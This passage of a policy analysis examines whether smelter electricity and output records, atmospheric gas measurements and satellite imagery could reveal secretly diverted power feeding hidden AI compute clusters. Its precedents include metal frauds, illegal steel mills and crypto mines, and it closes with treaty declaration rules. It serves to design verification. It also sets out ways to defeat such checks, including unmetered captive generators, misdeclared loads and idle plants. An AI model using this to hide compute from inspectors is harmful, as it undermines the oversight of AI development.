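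Using warehouse companies they trusted did not protect lenders. Business Recorder's *Qingdao scandal casts a long shadow over metal markets* reports that Mercuria, a trading house caught up in the fraud, argued in court that the deception seemed to have begun at the first step of the verification chain, and that the well-known warehouse firms named on the receipts knew no more than their customers did. People with knowledge of the investigation told the reporters Burton and Wong that a Decheng affiliate ran the logistics in one of the port's bonded zones, which would mean that the people issuing the evidence had close ties to those who needed it falsified.

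Stocks were also difficult to check after the alarm had been raised. CITIC Resources, a Chinese company with alumina at the port, told investors that a court had been unable to secure more than 100,000 tonnes of it. Traders told Burton and Wong that at least two firms had moved metal out as soon as the news broke.

Banks tightened credit after Qingdao, and warehouse companies added security features to their receipts. Forged receipts for nickel still appeared a few years later, according to Fastmarkets' *The biggest warehouse frauds of recent times*. The security features make receipts harder to copy, but they do little to stop a dishonest issuer.

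In 2022 the same problem recurred with aluminium in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. At the end of May, a company went to a warehouse to collect ingots it had bought, and traders discovered that several parties held documents for the same metal. *Duplicate Pledges Cause Crisis of Trust in China's Spot Metals Market* (Huang, 2022) describes a run on the warehouses as traders rushed to claim what they believed was theirs, and says police had to intervene at some warehouses. Mining Weekly's *Chinese traders find aluminum stocks they financed may not exist* reports that creditors who went to confirm their stocks found less metal than the receipts listed.

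The Japan Times (2022) put the loans at more than 500 million yuan, or about $75 million. At roughly 20,000 yuan a tonne, that would have paid for 25,000 tonnes of aluminium. In a separate case, more than 20 companies were suspected of pledging the same aluminium several times. Global Trade Review's *China aluminium fraud allegations suggest lessons not learned from Qingdao* cites a report that the stocks were worth billions of yuan.

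In a scheme that ended in the same month, a trader and his associates, including several warehouse managers, sold aluminium that did not exist and promised to buy it back later. They obtained 7.6 billion yuan between the end of 2017 and May 2022, according to AlCircle's *From metal mogul to mastermind*, and the trader received a life sentence. The promise probably helped keep the fraud going, because a buyer who expects to sell the metal back has little reason to collect it.

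These cases show why an inspector should not accept a claim that unsold metal is in a warehouse until someone has counted it. Counting 62,500 tonnes of ingots would be easy, since even stacked two metres high they would cover more than a hectare. The inspector should also have the metal in every warehouse counted at about the same time. Much of the metal at Qingdao was real, so a lender who visited alone could have seen a full warehouse without learning that other lenders had a claim on it.

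### When the state controls the records

Firms and traders, not governments, carried out these frauds. The one in Foshan came to light when buyers and creditors went to claim their metal. A smelter owner who invented output would also have to bribe or deceive people at three other organisations, any of whom could expose him. The alumina refinery would have invoices for 844,000 tonnes, the railway would have charged for moving that amount, and the tax office would expect to find a buyer for every sale.

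If the government had ordered the diversion, it could tell the railway, the tax office and the customs service what to record. Their records could then match even if the metal was never made. A state-owned refinery could report alumina it never made, and a state-owned factory could report using aluminium it never received. Each false figure would create another gap elsewhere in the supply chain. The invented alumina, for example, would need about 300,000 tonnes of bauxite, so the mine or the port would also have to falsify its records.

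How much the state would have to falsify depends on which goods in the supply chain cross its borders. Bahrain and Iceland import their alumina and export most of their metal, so foreign companies would hold records of both. If the alumina exporters' combined figures were accurate to 3 per cent, a shortfall of 121,000 tonnes would be about four standard deviations. This check would supplement the comparison of aluminium exports with customers' import records, and falsifying the records for one would not help the state pass the other.

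China could keep nearly all of the supply chain within its borders. It refines most of its own alumina and uses most of its own aluminium. It imports well over 100 million tonnes of bauxite a year, so 300,000 tonnes would make no visible difference.

A state would still have to involve many more people than a private owner, and some of them might talk. It might prefer to move real alumina and real metal between its own plants, because ordinary employees could then keep honest records of each delivery without knowing its purpose. An inspector who could see only documents would have little chance of detecting this.

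### Measuring smelters through the air

Smelters release two perfluorocarbon (PFC) gases that scientists can detect thousands of kilometres away. When a cell runs short of alumina, its voltage jumps and the fluoride salt begins to break down, which engineers call an anode effect. Fluorine from the salt combines with carbon from the anode to make tetrafluoromethane (CF₄) and smaller amounts of hexafluoroethane (C₂F₆). The gases last for thousands of years, so almost none is lost on the way to a measuring station.

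Electronics factories also release both gases, but they emit about four-tenths as much C₂F₆ as CF₄ by weight, compared with about a tenth for smelters. Püschel, Vojta and colleagues, in *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, use this difference to attribute about 81 per cent of the world's CF₄ to aluminium.

To work out where the gases came from, Püschel and colleagues collected measurements from 52 stations around the world. For each sample, they traced 50,000 simulated particles back from the station through the previous 100 days of weather to see where the air had been. They adjusted an existing emissions inventory, region by region, until the simulated concentrations matched the measured ones, a method called inversion.

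The results are much higher than the emissions that governments and industries report. Püschel and colleagues find that global CF₄ emissions from 2018 to 2023 were 2.6 times the figure in EDGAR, a widely used inventory. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) estimates from measurements at nine stations inside China that the country emitted 8,300 tonnes of CF₄ in 2021, with a 68 per cent uncertainty range of 7,700 to 8,900. For the years in which China had sent official figures to the United Nations, those figures were only 34 to 41 per cent of the paper's estimates.

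Atmospheric measurements can show that a country's official emissions figures are much too low, but finding one smelter's missing output is far harder. Püschel and colleagues cite industry estimates that China's smelters emitted 6,700 tonnes of CF₄ in 2023, or about 0.16 kg per tonne of aluminium. At that rate the example smelter would emit 80 tonnes a year, and the diversion would reduce this by 10 tonnes. An and colleagues' national figure is uncertain by about 600 tonnes in either direction. Even if every smelter in China cut its output by 12 per cent, the drop in emissions would be less than two standard deviations in a single year.

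Looking at a smaller area does not solve the problem. Püschel and colleagues' finest grid squares are one degree wide, or roughly 100 km, and a square that size can contain several smelters. They also assume an initial uncertainty of 500 per cent in each square. An and colleagues divided China into seven regions and still found large year-to-year swings in some, which they thought might reflect too few measurements. They averaged several years to find the trends.

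A sampler next to the plant would remove the problem of distance, but the amount of gas depends on how often cells run short of alumina, which causes anode effects, as well as on how much metal they make. A careful crew can produce the same tonnage with far fewer anode effects. Industry estimates for China rose from 3,500 tonnes of CF₄ in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023, a much faster increase than in aluminium output. In 2019 the inversions showed Chinese emissions falling by about 20 per cent, while aluminium production fell by only 4 per cent. Püschel and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference and suspect the fall in emissions may partly be an error in the method.

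The measurements also depend partly on the state, because An and colleagues relied on stations belonging to the China Meteorological Administration. Püschel and colleagues used the same data, so the close agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. Püschel and colleagues did not have the agency's measurements for 2022 and 2023, and their estimates for China became much less certain. Earlier studies that relied on a station in South Korea differed from An and colleagues' CF₄ estimates by about 24 per cent on average, partly because that station is not very sensitive to emissions from the northwest, where China makes much of its aluminium.

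### Measuring steelworks by their heat

Satellites can image individual steelworks, a great advantage over sampling the atmosphere. Blast furnaces and the vessels that convert iron to steel are hot enough to glow in short-wave infrared. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record this light in pixels 20 metres across, small enough to separate one furnace from another.

*Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests the method on two ArcelorMittal plants in northern Spain. The researchers examined 1,246 satellite observations from 2016 to 2024, counted how often each part of a plant appeared unusually hot, and compared the yearly totals with steel and iron production.

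They report R² values usually above 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. These values are less impressive than they look because the researchers forced each line through zero, and the usual formula for R² then gives a high score to almost any pair of fairly steady series. Two unrelated series that each varied by 10 per cent around their averages would score about 0.98. The researchers also had no production figures for individual plants, so they divided Spain's national figures in proportion to each plant's capacity. They therefore never tested whether satellite data could be used to estimate how much steel one plant had made.

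In a better test, the researchers fitted the method to data from 2016 to 2023 and then estimated national production in 2024. The estimates for Spain ranged from 9 per cent too low to 6 per cent too high, depending on the measure of heat used. The highest estimate for France was 15 per cent too high, and all three estimates for Germany were 13 to 15 per cent too low.

TransitionZero, a climate-data organisation, found similar errors with monthly figures in *The Spotlight Effect* (2021). The average error against national statistics was 18 per cent, ranging from 9 to 28 per cent between countries. Errors at a single plant could well be larger, because mistakes at different plants partly cancel in a national total. TransitionZero's *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) covers 345 plants and says the estimates are difficult to test because production data from individual sites is lacking.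 Cloud also hides the furnaces on many days.

TransitionZero supplies the steel estimates for Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes monthly emissions for individual factories and power stations around the world. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) explains that the coalition generally estimates a plant's output by multiplying its capacity by the share in use, then multiplies that output by the expected emissions per tonne. Peer-reviewed methods account for 99 per cent of the coalition's emissions estimates for power but only 37 per cent of those for manufacturing.

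A more basic problem with using these figures to catch over-reporting is that Climate TRACE starts from all the production data it can find. It uses satellite observations to help divide the totals among plants, because it has too little data from real sites to train a model on. If a country's reported total included invented steel, the method would spread the invented tonnes across the country's steelworks. The estimates could then agree with the official figures because they were derived from them.

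Satellite images are much better at showing that a furnace has stopped than at showing how many tonnes a plant has made. Climate TRACE reports that three of the four blast furnaces at Gary Works, a large American steelworks, had stopped by early May 2020 because of the pandemic, and the change was clear in infrared images. It estimates that production fell by about 25 per cent between the first and second quarters, which seems small with three of the four furnaces stopped. The shutdowns may have lasted for only part of the quarter, or the estimate may have relied on reported totals.

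The results from the Spanish plants are similar. Between 2019 and 2020, the satellite measures fell by about 50 per cent at one plant's blast furnace and 30 per cent at the other's steelmaking vessels. The researchers advise treating these figures as general trends. A fall of 12 per cent would be within the method's ordinary error, and diverting electricity from an integrated works might cause no fall at all. Heat images would help mainly if an operator claimed output from a furnace that had been cold for months.

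Neither TransitionZero's method nor the Spanish one covers aluminium, and smelters would be difficult targets for both. The salt in the cells is at about 960 °C, but it lies under a crust, covers and a roof, so a satellite detects only a warm building. Thermal cameras designed for lower temperatures might do better. SatVu, a British company that sells such images, advertises 3.5-metre resolution by day and night, which should be enough to distinguish a closed potline from a working one. If the example smelter's operator switched off 46 neighbouring cells, an analyst might notice a long cool strip of roof, but the roof would probably look much the same as before if he switched off 46 cells scattered along the potlines or lowered the current in every potline.

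## Has comparing electricity with output exposed hidden activity before?

The closest precedents are from China and Libya, where tip-offs, site visits, police raids and a corruption case exposed hidden activity that used large amounts of electricity. Governments did not find it by comparing electricity with output. Electricity records were more useful afterwards, when officials wanted to shut a plant down and keep it shut. In the best-known comparison of energy with output, an economist questioned the growth of China's whole economy, and similar doubts were still in the news 17 years later.

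| Hidden activity | Size | What exposed it | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal steel mills across China | 30–50 million t in 2016 | Site inspections and tip-offs | Up to 15 years |
| An unlicensed steel project in Ningxia, China | Half built, no output yet | A tip-off | 8 months |
| A cryptocurrency mine in Fuzhou, China | 160,000 machines | The fall of the official who protected it | About 4 years |
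| Cryptocurrency mines in Zliten, Libya | Not known | Police raids | Not known |

### Illegal steel in China

Until 2017, small Chinese mills made tens of millions of tonnes of steel a year that never appeared in the official figures. They melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal with a magnetic field instead of an electric arc. These furnaces are cheap and need little land, but they give poor control over the steel's composition. Jiang (2016) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that some of the steel was so brittle that it broke when thrown on the ground.

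Most of the mills had no licence, so nobody knew how many there were. In March 2017 S&P Global gave estimates of 80 to 120 million tonnes for their annual capacity and 30 to 50 million for their 2016 output. Official steel output in 2016 was 808 million tonnes. Market participants told S&P Global that the statistics bureau left induction-furnace steel out of this total, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2018) also says official statistics did not measure the illegal mills' output. By July 2017 the government claimed to have closed 140 million tonnes of capacity (Argus Media, *China starts new checks on excess steel capacity*, 2018), which was more than S&P Global's highest estimate.

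The missing steel showed up more clearly in scrap than in electricity, but only after the mills had closed. A recycling industry group estimated that induction furnaces had used about 60 million tonnes of scrap in 2016, none of it in official statistics, according to AIST's *Previously Unreported Data Accounts for China's Scrap Use Increase*. At 1.1 tonnes of scrap per tonne of steel, that would have made about 55 million tonnes of steel, slightly more than S&P Global's upper figure. In 2017 most of this scrap went to legal mills instead, and China's recorded scrap use jumped. The gap would have been hard to find earlier because nobody had a good figure for the scrap supply. SteelOrbis' *WSD Strategic Insights CI* lists the amount of old scrap recovered in 2016 and 2017 as still unknown to analysts.

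The mills' induction furnaces had no gas burners to supply some of the heat, so they probably needed at least 0.5 MWh of electricity per tonne of steel. At that rate, making 30 to 50 million tonnes a year would have taken 15 to 25 TWh annually, or 17 to 29 times as much as the hidden cluster in the running example.

Even so, an analyst who compared national electricity use with national steel output would probably have missed the illegal mills. If statisticians had counted all the mills' electricity as the steel industry's but none of their steel, each tonne of official output would have seemed to need an extra 19 to 31 kWh. That is less than the 45 kWh a tonne that dirtier scrap alone can add at an arc furnace.

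### How officials found the mills

Officials had known for years that the mills existed. China had had a policy against induction-furnace steel since 2002, and the head of a state planning institute told Jiang that the furnaces had been due for elimination for ten years but had spread out of control. Officials struggled to find individual mills and to make local officials close them.

The operators were good at avoiding inspectors. According to S&P Global, some took their equipment apart before an inspection and put it back together afterwards. Others added processing units that they never ran, to look like legitimate businesses. The operators tended not to issue invoices, employed few permanent staff, sold their steel locally and allegedly put forged labels of reputable steelmakers on it. CRU, a metals consultancy, adds that many of the mills were in remote places.

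The crackdown began with Huada Iron and Steel, a company in Jiangsu province. In July 2016 the authorities announced that it had illegally made up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel. *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (State Council of China, 2016) reports that later inspections found 63 more offenders. The government held more than 100 officials, including two provincial vice-governors, accountable for Huada and one other producer.

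If Huada made all 175,000 tonnes in one year, its furnaces drew about 10 MW on average. A diversion of that size would be far too small to detect at the example smelter. But Huada used all its electricity to make an illegal product, so a monthly bill might have been enough to arouse suspicion if anyone had been looking for illegal mills.

Instead, the central government sent a State Council team to survey three cities in Jiangsu on 24–27 November 2016. The team found illegal steel capacity, according to SMM's *China Steel Capacity Elimination to Target Intermediate Frequency Furnace Next Year* (2016). By 6 December the campaign had reached Hebei, the main steelmaking province, S&P Global (2017) reports. Later that month the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, issued its *Supplementary notice on resolutely restricting illegal new production capacity*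 (2016), which ordered every province to check all its steel firms and submit a list of offenders by 20 January.

Members of the public helped inspectors find illegal producers. Jiang reports that environmental inspectors in Hubei received complaints about small mills near a power station in the city of Daye. After the ban, residents' tips led inspectors in Tianjin to two more illegal producers, and a team in Hunan caught another producer restoring its equipment, according to Yicai Global's *Several Ferrous Waste and Scrap Steel Manufacturers Who Try to Defy Ban*.

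A tip-off can also expose a steel plant before it starts production, when comparing electricity with output would not reveal it. A ferroalloy company in Ningxia began building an unlicensed steelmaking line in August 2017. According to a 2018 NDRC circular, the provincial authorities received a tip on 12 April that year and began checking the next day, and the county government stopped the work a week after the tip. The company had already spent 199 million yuan and put up most of the steel frame, but it could not yet make steel.

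### How officials used electricity records

Once the authorities had found the furnaces, they could easily stop them by cutting the power. Jiang reports that the grid company in Xinyi, the city in Jiangsu where Huada was based, cut power to firms' induction furnaces. From January 2017 the government also charged a higher electricity price to producers it planned to phase out, according to the State Council of China (2017).

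Officials then began to use electricity records to look for mills that had reopened. A notice from the city government of Fushun, in north-eastern China, set out the procedure in November 2017:

1. Government departments list the city's steel-related firms and decide which customers count as large users of electricity.
2. Each month the power company tells the district governments how much electricity the listed firms used. For large users, it also reports the change since the month before.
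3. The district governments promptly visit the sites to check.

This is close to the check at a smelter, but it doesn't use output figures. If a mill is supposed to be closed, any large use of electricity is suspicious, so officials don't need to compare it with output. A foundry is harder to check because it can lawfully use the same kind of furnace to make castings. Fushun told its districts to keep a register of such foundries and inspect them regularly. To tell without a visit whether a foundry was secretly making steel, an official would have needed to know how many tonnes of castings it made as well as how much electricity it used.

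Besides checking electricity use, the city opened a telephone line for tip-offs. It also told the construction, water and transport departments to look for the banned steel at building sites, so that investigators could trace it back to the mill.

The national government took up the same idea. In 2019 an official of the industry ministry said it would use satellites and electricity monitoring to look for unwanted steel production, according to China Services Info's *China to maintain high pressure on steel overcapacity*. The Chinese review *Research progress of air pollution prevention and control based on enterprise electricity consumption data* covers methods of using electricity records to identify unlicensed polluters and firms that secretly release emissions. It concludes that the records allow precise supervision, especially of small firms that environmental inspectors struggle to cover.

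These methods are suited to finding illegal mills that hid from inspectors. An operator who dismantled his furnace before each inspection still had to run it between visits, and the power company would have a record of the electricity it used. But the accounts of the steel campaign include no named mill that officials first found through its electricity use, so the evidence for the method is that governments chose to adopt it.

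Fushun's procedure would also miss a furnace powered by a captive plant, unless the plant's owner had to report its generation. By the end of 2017 China had 142 GW of coal-fired captive plants, according to IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018).

### Cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mining resembles a hidden AI cluster more closely than steelmaking does, because it also fills a building with computers that run day and night. The computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles that verify transactions, and the winners receive new coins. Where mining is illegal, the operator has to give another explanation for the electricity use.

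The mine in the city of Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, was larger than the example cluster. From 2017 to 2020 a company there ran 160,000 machines that used 10 per cent of the city's electricity, according to the South China Morning Post. Mining machines of that period typically drew 1 to 1.5 kW each, so they would have needed around 200 MW if they had all run at once.

Xiao Yi, who led Fuzhou as its Communist Party secretary, hid the activity and presented the company as a model of the local digital economy. He asked government departments to fabricate statistics and change how they categorized the company's electricity use. When other officials visited, he had the company "put up a performance" for them. He also helped it raise 2.4 billion yuan.

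Anyone billing for a tenth of a city's electricity would almost certainly have noticed the customer. The records existed, but the people who could read them either reported to Xiao or saw only the false category. Xiao's relationship with the mine's owner led to his downfall, according to The Block (2021). A court later sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power, Shen reports.

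A smelter operator could try the same trick by declaring a 100 MW cluster as a new casting line, so that all the smelter's electricity use seemed accounted for. An inspector would have to see the equipment to catch this, and a guided tour might not be enough.

Electricity figures contributed to China's wider campaign against cryptocurrency mining. Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown* (2021), a Bloomberg report, says the authorities acted after concluding that mining farms' electricity use was a key reason for rising coal demand in some areas. The government was worried about illegal and dangerous coal extraction. This is the best example here of electricity use drawing attention to computing, but it concerned a whole industry that the government already knew about, and officials could not tell from a regional total which buildings to search.

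In Libya, cryptocurrency miners used an iron factory as cover. In June 2023 prosecutors arrested ten Chinese nationals over a mine in a disused iron factory in the city of Zliten, according to The New Arab's *10 Chinese nationals arrested in Libya crypto-mine raid* (2023). Al-Monitor (2023) reports that interior ministry agents detained 50 Chinese nationals in a raid there that month. In November 2025 a Tripoli court sentenced nine people to three years in prison for mining inside the Zliten iron factory, according to Libya Update's *3-year prison sentence for 9 defendants who used the Zliten factory* (2025). The factory may be the same one, and the sentences may even be part of the same case.

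The factory raided in 2023 had stopped making iron, so a large electrical load would have been enough to alert an inspector without comparing it with output. None of the reports attributes the discovery to a meter reading, though the police may have had unpublished reasons for their searches.

The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) cites an estimate that mining used about 0.855 TWh a year, or 2 per cent of Libya's electricity output. That is equivalent to a steady 98 MW, almost exactly the diversion at the example smelter. The mining was spread over many sites and was large enough to become a national issue.

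Power companies have another way to catch miners who do not pay for their electricity at all. They can compare the electricity a local line carries with the amount billed to customers on that line, and any unbilled electricity shows up as a loss. This would not catch the operator of the example smelter, who pays for all his electricity and misstates only its purpose.

### The cases nobody found

The known cases probably make hidden activity seem easier to find than it is, because undiscovered cases go unrecorded. In Jiangsu, for example, the public knew of one offender in July 2016. By the end of the year, inspectors had found 63 more because they searched the whole province. Nobody has made a comparable search for diverted electricity at smelters.

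There is also no record of how often electricity data pointed to the wrong firm. Fushun's districts had to visit firms after receiving the monthly figures, but the city does not seem to have published how many visits followed a rise in electricity use, or how many found nothing wrong. Without those numbers, an inspectorate could not use Fushun's experience to set its own threshold for investigating a firm.

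In all these cases a government was investigating people in its own territory. Its officials could enter buildings uninvited, arrest the people inside and order the power company to hand over records. Foreign inspectors would have none of these powers unless an agreement granted some of them.

Even with these powers, officials sometimes did nothing. The illegal mills kept running for years after the central government turned against them, and the government punished local and provincial officials as well as the owners. At Fuzhou, the person best placed to expose the mine was protecting it. A higher level of government eventually stepped in in both cases, but there would be no higher domestic authority to do so if a national government were hiding a cluster.

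### The dispute over China's growth figures

Economists have used the comparison without any right to inspect, but it did not give a clear answer when applied to a whole country. In 2001 Thomas Rawski pointed out in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?* that China's official output had grown by 24.7 per cent between 1997 and 2000 while its energy use had fallen by 12.8 per cent. If both figures were right, the economy had cut its energy use per unit of output by 30 per cent in three years. Rawski thought this implausible and concluded that officials had exaggerated growth.

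Rawski compared China with other periods of fast growth in Asia:

| Period | Official growth in output | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–61 | 52.8% | +40.1% |
| Taiwan, 1967–71 | 49.7% | +85.2% |
| South Korea, 1977–81 | 21.6% | +33.6% |
| China, 1987–91 | 31.8% | +19.8% |
| China, 1997–2001 | 34.5% | −5.5% |

Energy use fell only in the last case. Rawski also had evidence that did not depend on energy. Official industrial production rose by 10.75 per cent in 1998, although physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Air travel on domestic routes grew by only 2.2 per cent that year. He reasoned that air travel should have grown faster than the economy, because the airlines' customers were getting richer and a price war had cut fares. He therefore considered 2.2 per cent a generous upper limit for economic growth in 1998, compared with the official figure of 7.8 per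 cent.

Rawski could not determine the true figure from the mismatch. He suggested that the economy had grown by between 0.4 and 11.4 per cent from 1997 to 2001, but described his annual estimates as "little more than guesses". An inspector would have the same difficulty if he knew that a plant's figures were inconsistent but not which of them was wrong.

Other researchers offered explanations that did not depend on invented output. China Economic Review's *Oil data raises doubts about GDP growth* argued that efficiency gains could explain part of the weak growth in coal and electricity use, as production moved away from wasteful state-owned firms. It favored oil use as a test. Oil use may have fallen in 2001, which suggested that growth was exaggerated, but the article added that smuggled oil might have returned after a crackdown, in which case the country would have used more oil than the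 records showed. An unmetered power line at a smelter would likewise make actual electricity use higher than recorded use.

Movshuk (2002) examined two reasons why official growth figures might be too high. Local officials were under political pressure to report good results, and statisticians used outdated methods that underestimated inflation. Underestimating inflation would exaggerate growth even if every factory reported honestly, because some of the rise in prices would count as a rise in output.

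Part of the mismatch later turned out to come from errors in the energy figures. China raised its estimate of energy use in 2000 by 6.3 per cent after an economic census and by another 5.3 per cent after the next one, or about 12 per cent in total, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China* (2010). If the 1997 figure had stayed the same, energy use would have fallen by only 2.4 per cent over the three years, not 12.8. The real correction was probably smaller, because the censuses may have raised the 1997 figure too, but the Carnegie Endowment says that the largest revision was to 2000. Rawski had treated the energy figures as more reliable than the output figures, but the estimate for 2000 was later raised by about as much as the fall he was trying to explain.

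An invented example shows how much a change in industrial structure could explain. Suppose heavy industry makes a quarter of a country's output but uses 70 per cent of its energy. If heavy industry stands still for three years while everything else grows by a third, total output rises by 24.7 per cent but energy use by only about 10 per cent. Efficiency gains would have to account for the rest of the difference:

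| Change in energy use, 1997–2000 | Yearly efficiency gain needed if all industries grew equally | Yearly gain needed if heavy industry stood still |
|---|---|---|
| −12.8%, the figure Rawski had | 11.2% | 7.4% |
| −2.4%, after both revisions | 7.8% | 3.9% |

On these assumptions, neither the change in structure nor the revisions alone would make the official growth figure believable. Together they reduce the necessary efficiency gain to about 4 per cent a year, which is fast but not absurd. The official figure could still be wrong, because Rawski's other evidence counts against it.

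The argument continued in January 2018, when the statistics bureau announced that energy use per unit of output had fallen by 3.7 per cent in 2017. Growth had sped up that year for the first time in seven years. Lelyveld (2018), in *China's Energy Claims Add to GDP Doubts*, treated the announcement as a new reason to question the growth figures.

An inspector at a smelter would avoid most of these problems. The plant makes one product and measures it in tonnes, so changes in industrial structure or mistakes about inflation could not distort the comparison.

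## What would an AI agreement have to require for the check to work?

An agreement would have to make each plant report its output and electricity use every month. Smelters already record most of these figures for their own purposes. The agreement would also have to let inspectors enter every building and meter every source of power. The largest gap is captive power plants, which generate more than half of the electricity Chinese smelters use and may never pass it through a utility's meter.

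In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty in which the United States and China would lead other states in limiting AI training. They suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. Monthly accounts could catch a cluster installed after the inspectors' visit.

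### What each plant would have to declare

| Declaration | Suitable definition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly output | Liquid metal from the cells, before anyone adds scrap or alloying metals | Melted scrap could replace metal that the smelter never made |
| Monthly electricity | Everything that enters the site or that its generators produce, minus sales | A cluster could run on a line or generator missing from the total |
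| Other loads | Every load above 1 MW outside the potlines, with its location and its own meter | The operator could exaggerate what the casthouse uses |
| Inputs | Deliveries and stocks of alumina, coke, pitch and anodes | Inspectors would struggle to disprove invented output |
| Normal consumption | MWh per tonne, measured at an initial inspection | A cluster already running would become part of the baseline |

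The agreement would define output as the International Aluminium Institute does. The institute's definition of electricity use, from *Primary Aluminium Smelting Power Consumption*, is less suitable because it covers only smelting, so an operator could follow it honestly and still leave out a compute cluster. The agreement therefore needs the site's total electricity use as well as the smelting figure, and it would have to make reporting compulsory.

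The 1 MW limit for other loads, roughly 1,000 H100s, comes from Scher and Thiergart, who suggest it as a simple rule for deciding which data centres should register. If a plant had a declared data centre on its land, inspectors could also calculate how much power the listed chips should draw and compare that with the meter reading. Otherwise the owner could declare a small cluster and run a much larger one on the same supply. Scher and Thiergart warn that this calculation is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips.

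Domestic rules could help inspectors establish how much electricity smelters normally use. New smelting capacity in China must use no more than 13.0 MWh of alternating current per tonne of liquid aluminium, according to SMM's *Special Review for National Day*. This limit gives operators a reason to report low consumption to their government, whereas an operator diverting electricity to AI compute would want foreign inspectors to believe that his cells needed more. Inspectors should ask for domestic filings from before the agreement, when nobody had a reason to adjust them for a treaty.

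The initial inspection has to include a search of the buildings. Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, states would have 120 days to register all their clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Around day 10, inspectors would start investigating smelters and other sites with unusually high power use. If they had to visit the 89 Chinese smelters in Mysteel's survey by day 100, they would need to finish about one a day. Calibrating meters and measuring each plant's consumption would take longer, so inspectors could search the buildings on the first visit and set the baseline on a second.

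### Smelters with their own power stations

Chinese smelters generated 331 TWh of their own electricity in 2024 and bought another 253 TWh, according to International Aluminium Institute data in AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap?*. The electricity they generated was about 57 per cent of their total, enough to run 47 smelters like the one in the example. Smelters in the Gulf and India also generate much of their own power, but it is less clear how much of the aluminium made outside China depends on captive plants.

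According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Chinese companies used to choose smelter sites partly by whether local rules allowed a captive power plant, because generating their own power was cheaper. IHS Markit reported that in Xinjiang, a major smelting region, captive plants across all industries made up 49 per cent of coal-fired capacity at the end of 2017.

This dependence may be weakening. Coal supplied around 90 per cent of Chinese smelters' electricity in 2019, according to Ember's *As aluminium surges in China, so do carbon emissions*, and about 69 per cent in 2024, according to AlCircle's figures. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that the government wants clean energy to supply more than 30 per cent of the energy used in smelting. A smelter that switches to hydropower from the grid becomes easier to check, because the grid company meters it. Building its own solar farm would not make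 a smelter easier to check, and inspectors would have no fuel to weigh.

At a coal-fired captive plant, inspectors could check the electricity supply against the coal burned. Generating an extra 100 MW would take about 380,000 tonnes of coal a year, or roughly a thousand tonnes a day, assuming the plant is 38 per cent efficient and the coal holds 22 gigajoules per tonne. If the operator took the power from the potlines instead, the plant would burn no extra coal, but inspectors could still use its coal consumption to estimate how much electricity the smelter had received.

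This estimate would be less accurate than a meter reading. If the inspector knew the coal's energy content and the station's efficiency to 2 per cent each, his figure for an 800 MW supply would typically be wrong by 23 MW. Combined with a 2 per cent error in the smelter's normal consumption, this error would raise the alarm level from about 42 to 80 MW. A 100 MW diversion would then set off the alarm about three times in four.

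Inspectors' own meters on the generators would remove most of the extra error, but their position matters. A coal-fired station typically uses 5 to 8 per cent of its output to run its own pumps, fans and coal mills. For an 800 MW supply, that is 40 to 70 MW. If the inspectors put their meter after these loads, the operator could connect a cluster before the meter and report its consumption as station use. The inspectors should meter the generator's output and the station's own consumption separately.

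An agreement would have to give foreign inspectors access to smelters' power plants, similar to the access Chinese officials have already used for domestic inspections. In June 2017, two Chinese government agencies ordered on-site checks of smelters' own coal-fired power plants in six provinces, according to SMM's *Chinese Authorities to Examine Captive Power Plants at Aluminum Smelters* (2017).

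Metering smelters would not help if the cluster had its own undeclared generator. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to verify AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. A state that powered its chips this way would have no reason to divert electricity from a smelter, so the smelter's accounts would balance.

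### Idle plants that keep their supply

A smelter that makes no metal should use very little electricity, so an idle plant is easy to check if someone meters it. Without metering, an idle plant can hide more compute than a working one. The example smelter could use all 800 MW to power current hardware equivalent to around 800,000 H100s, and there would be no shortfall in metal because it would have declared no production.

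The duty to report should therefore depend on how much power a site can draw rather than on its metal output. A closed smelter would have to keep reporting until its owner removed the transformers, or until a declared data centre took over the power supply and came under the rules for chips.

China may have many such sites because its smelters have been moving. Argus Media's *Viewpoint* reports that capacity in hydropower-rich Yunnan grew from around 1.5 million tonnes in 2017 to more than 6 million in 2024 as producers moved it from coal-rich provinces. If all of that growth replaced older smelters, the old sites once drew about 7 GW in total. Some of their power stations have probably closed or now sell to the grid, but inspectors would have to establish what happened to each site's power supply.

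Idle potlines inside working smelters need a separate rule. The operator could cut power to the line by opening the switches that feed it, and inspectors could seal them open. The operator would have to give notice before restarting the line, which should be acceptable because a restart takes weeks or months anyway.

Inspectors should also check the reason an operator gives for stopping production. Yunnan's smelters lost more than 1 million tonnes of output to power shortages in 2022 and 2023, according to Argus Media. In a real shortage, a smelter's metered electricity use falls along with its output, so if only the output falls, the electricity is going somewhere else.

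### Secrecy and cost

Smelting companies have good commercial reasons to keep their figures private. A competitor who knew a plant's electricity use could estimate its costs, and a trader who heard early that a potline had stopped could profit from the news. Governments have reasons too, since monthly figures for every large plant would help an adversary find weak points in a country's grid.

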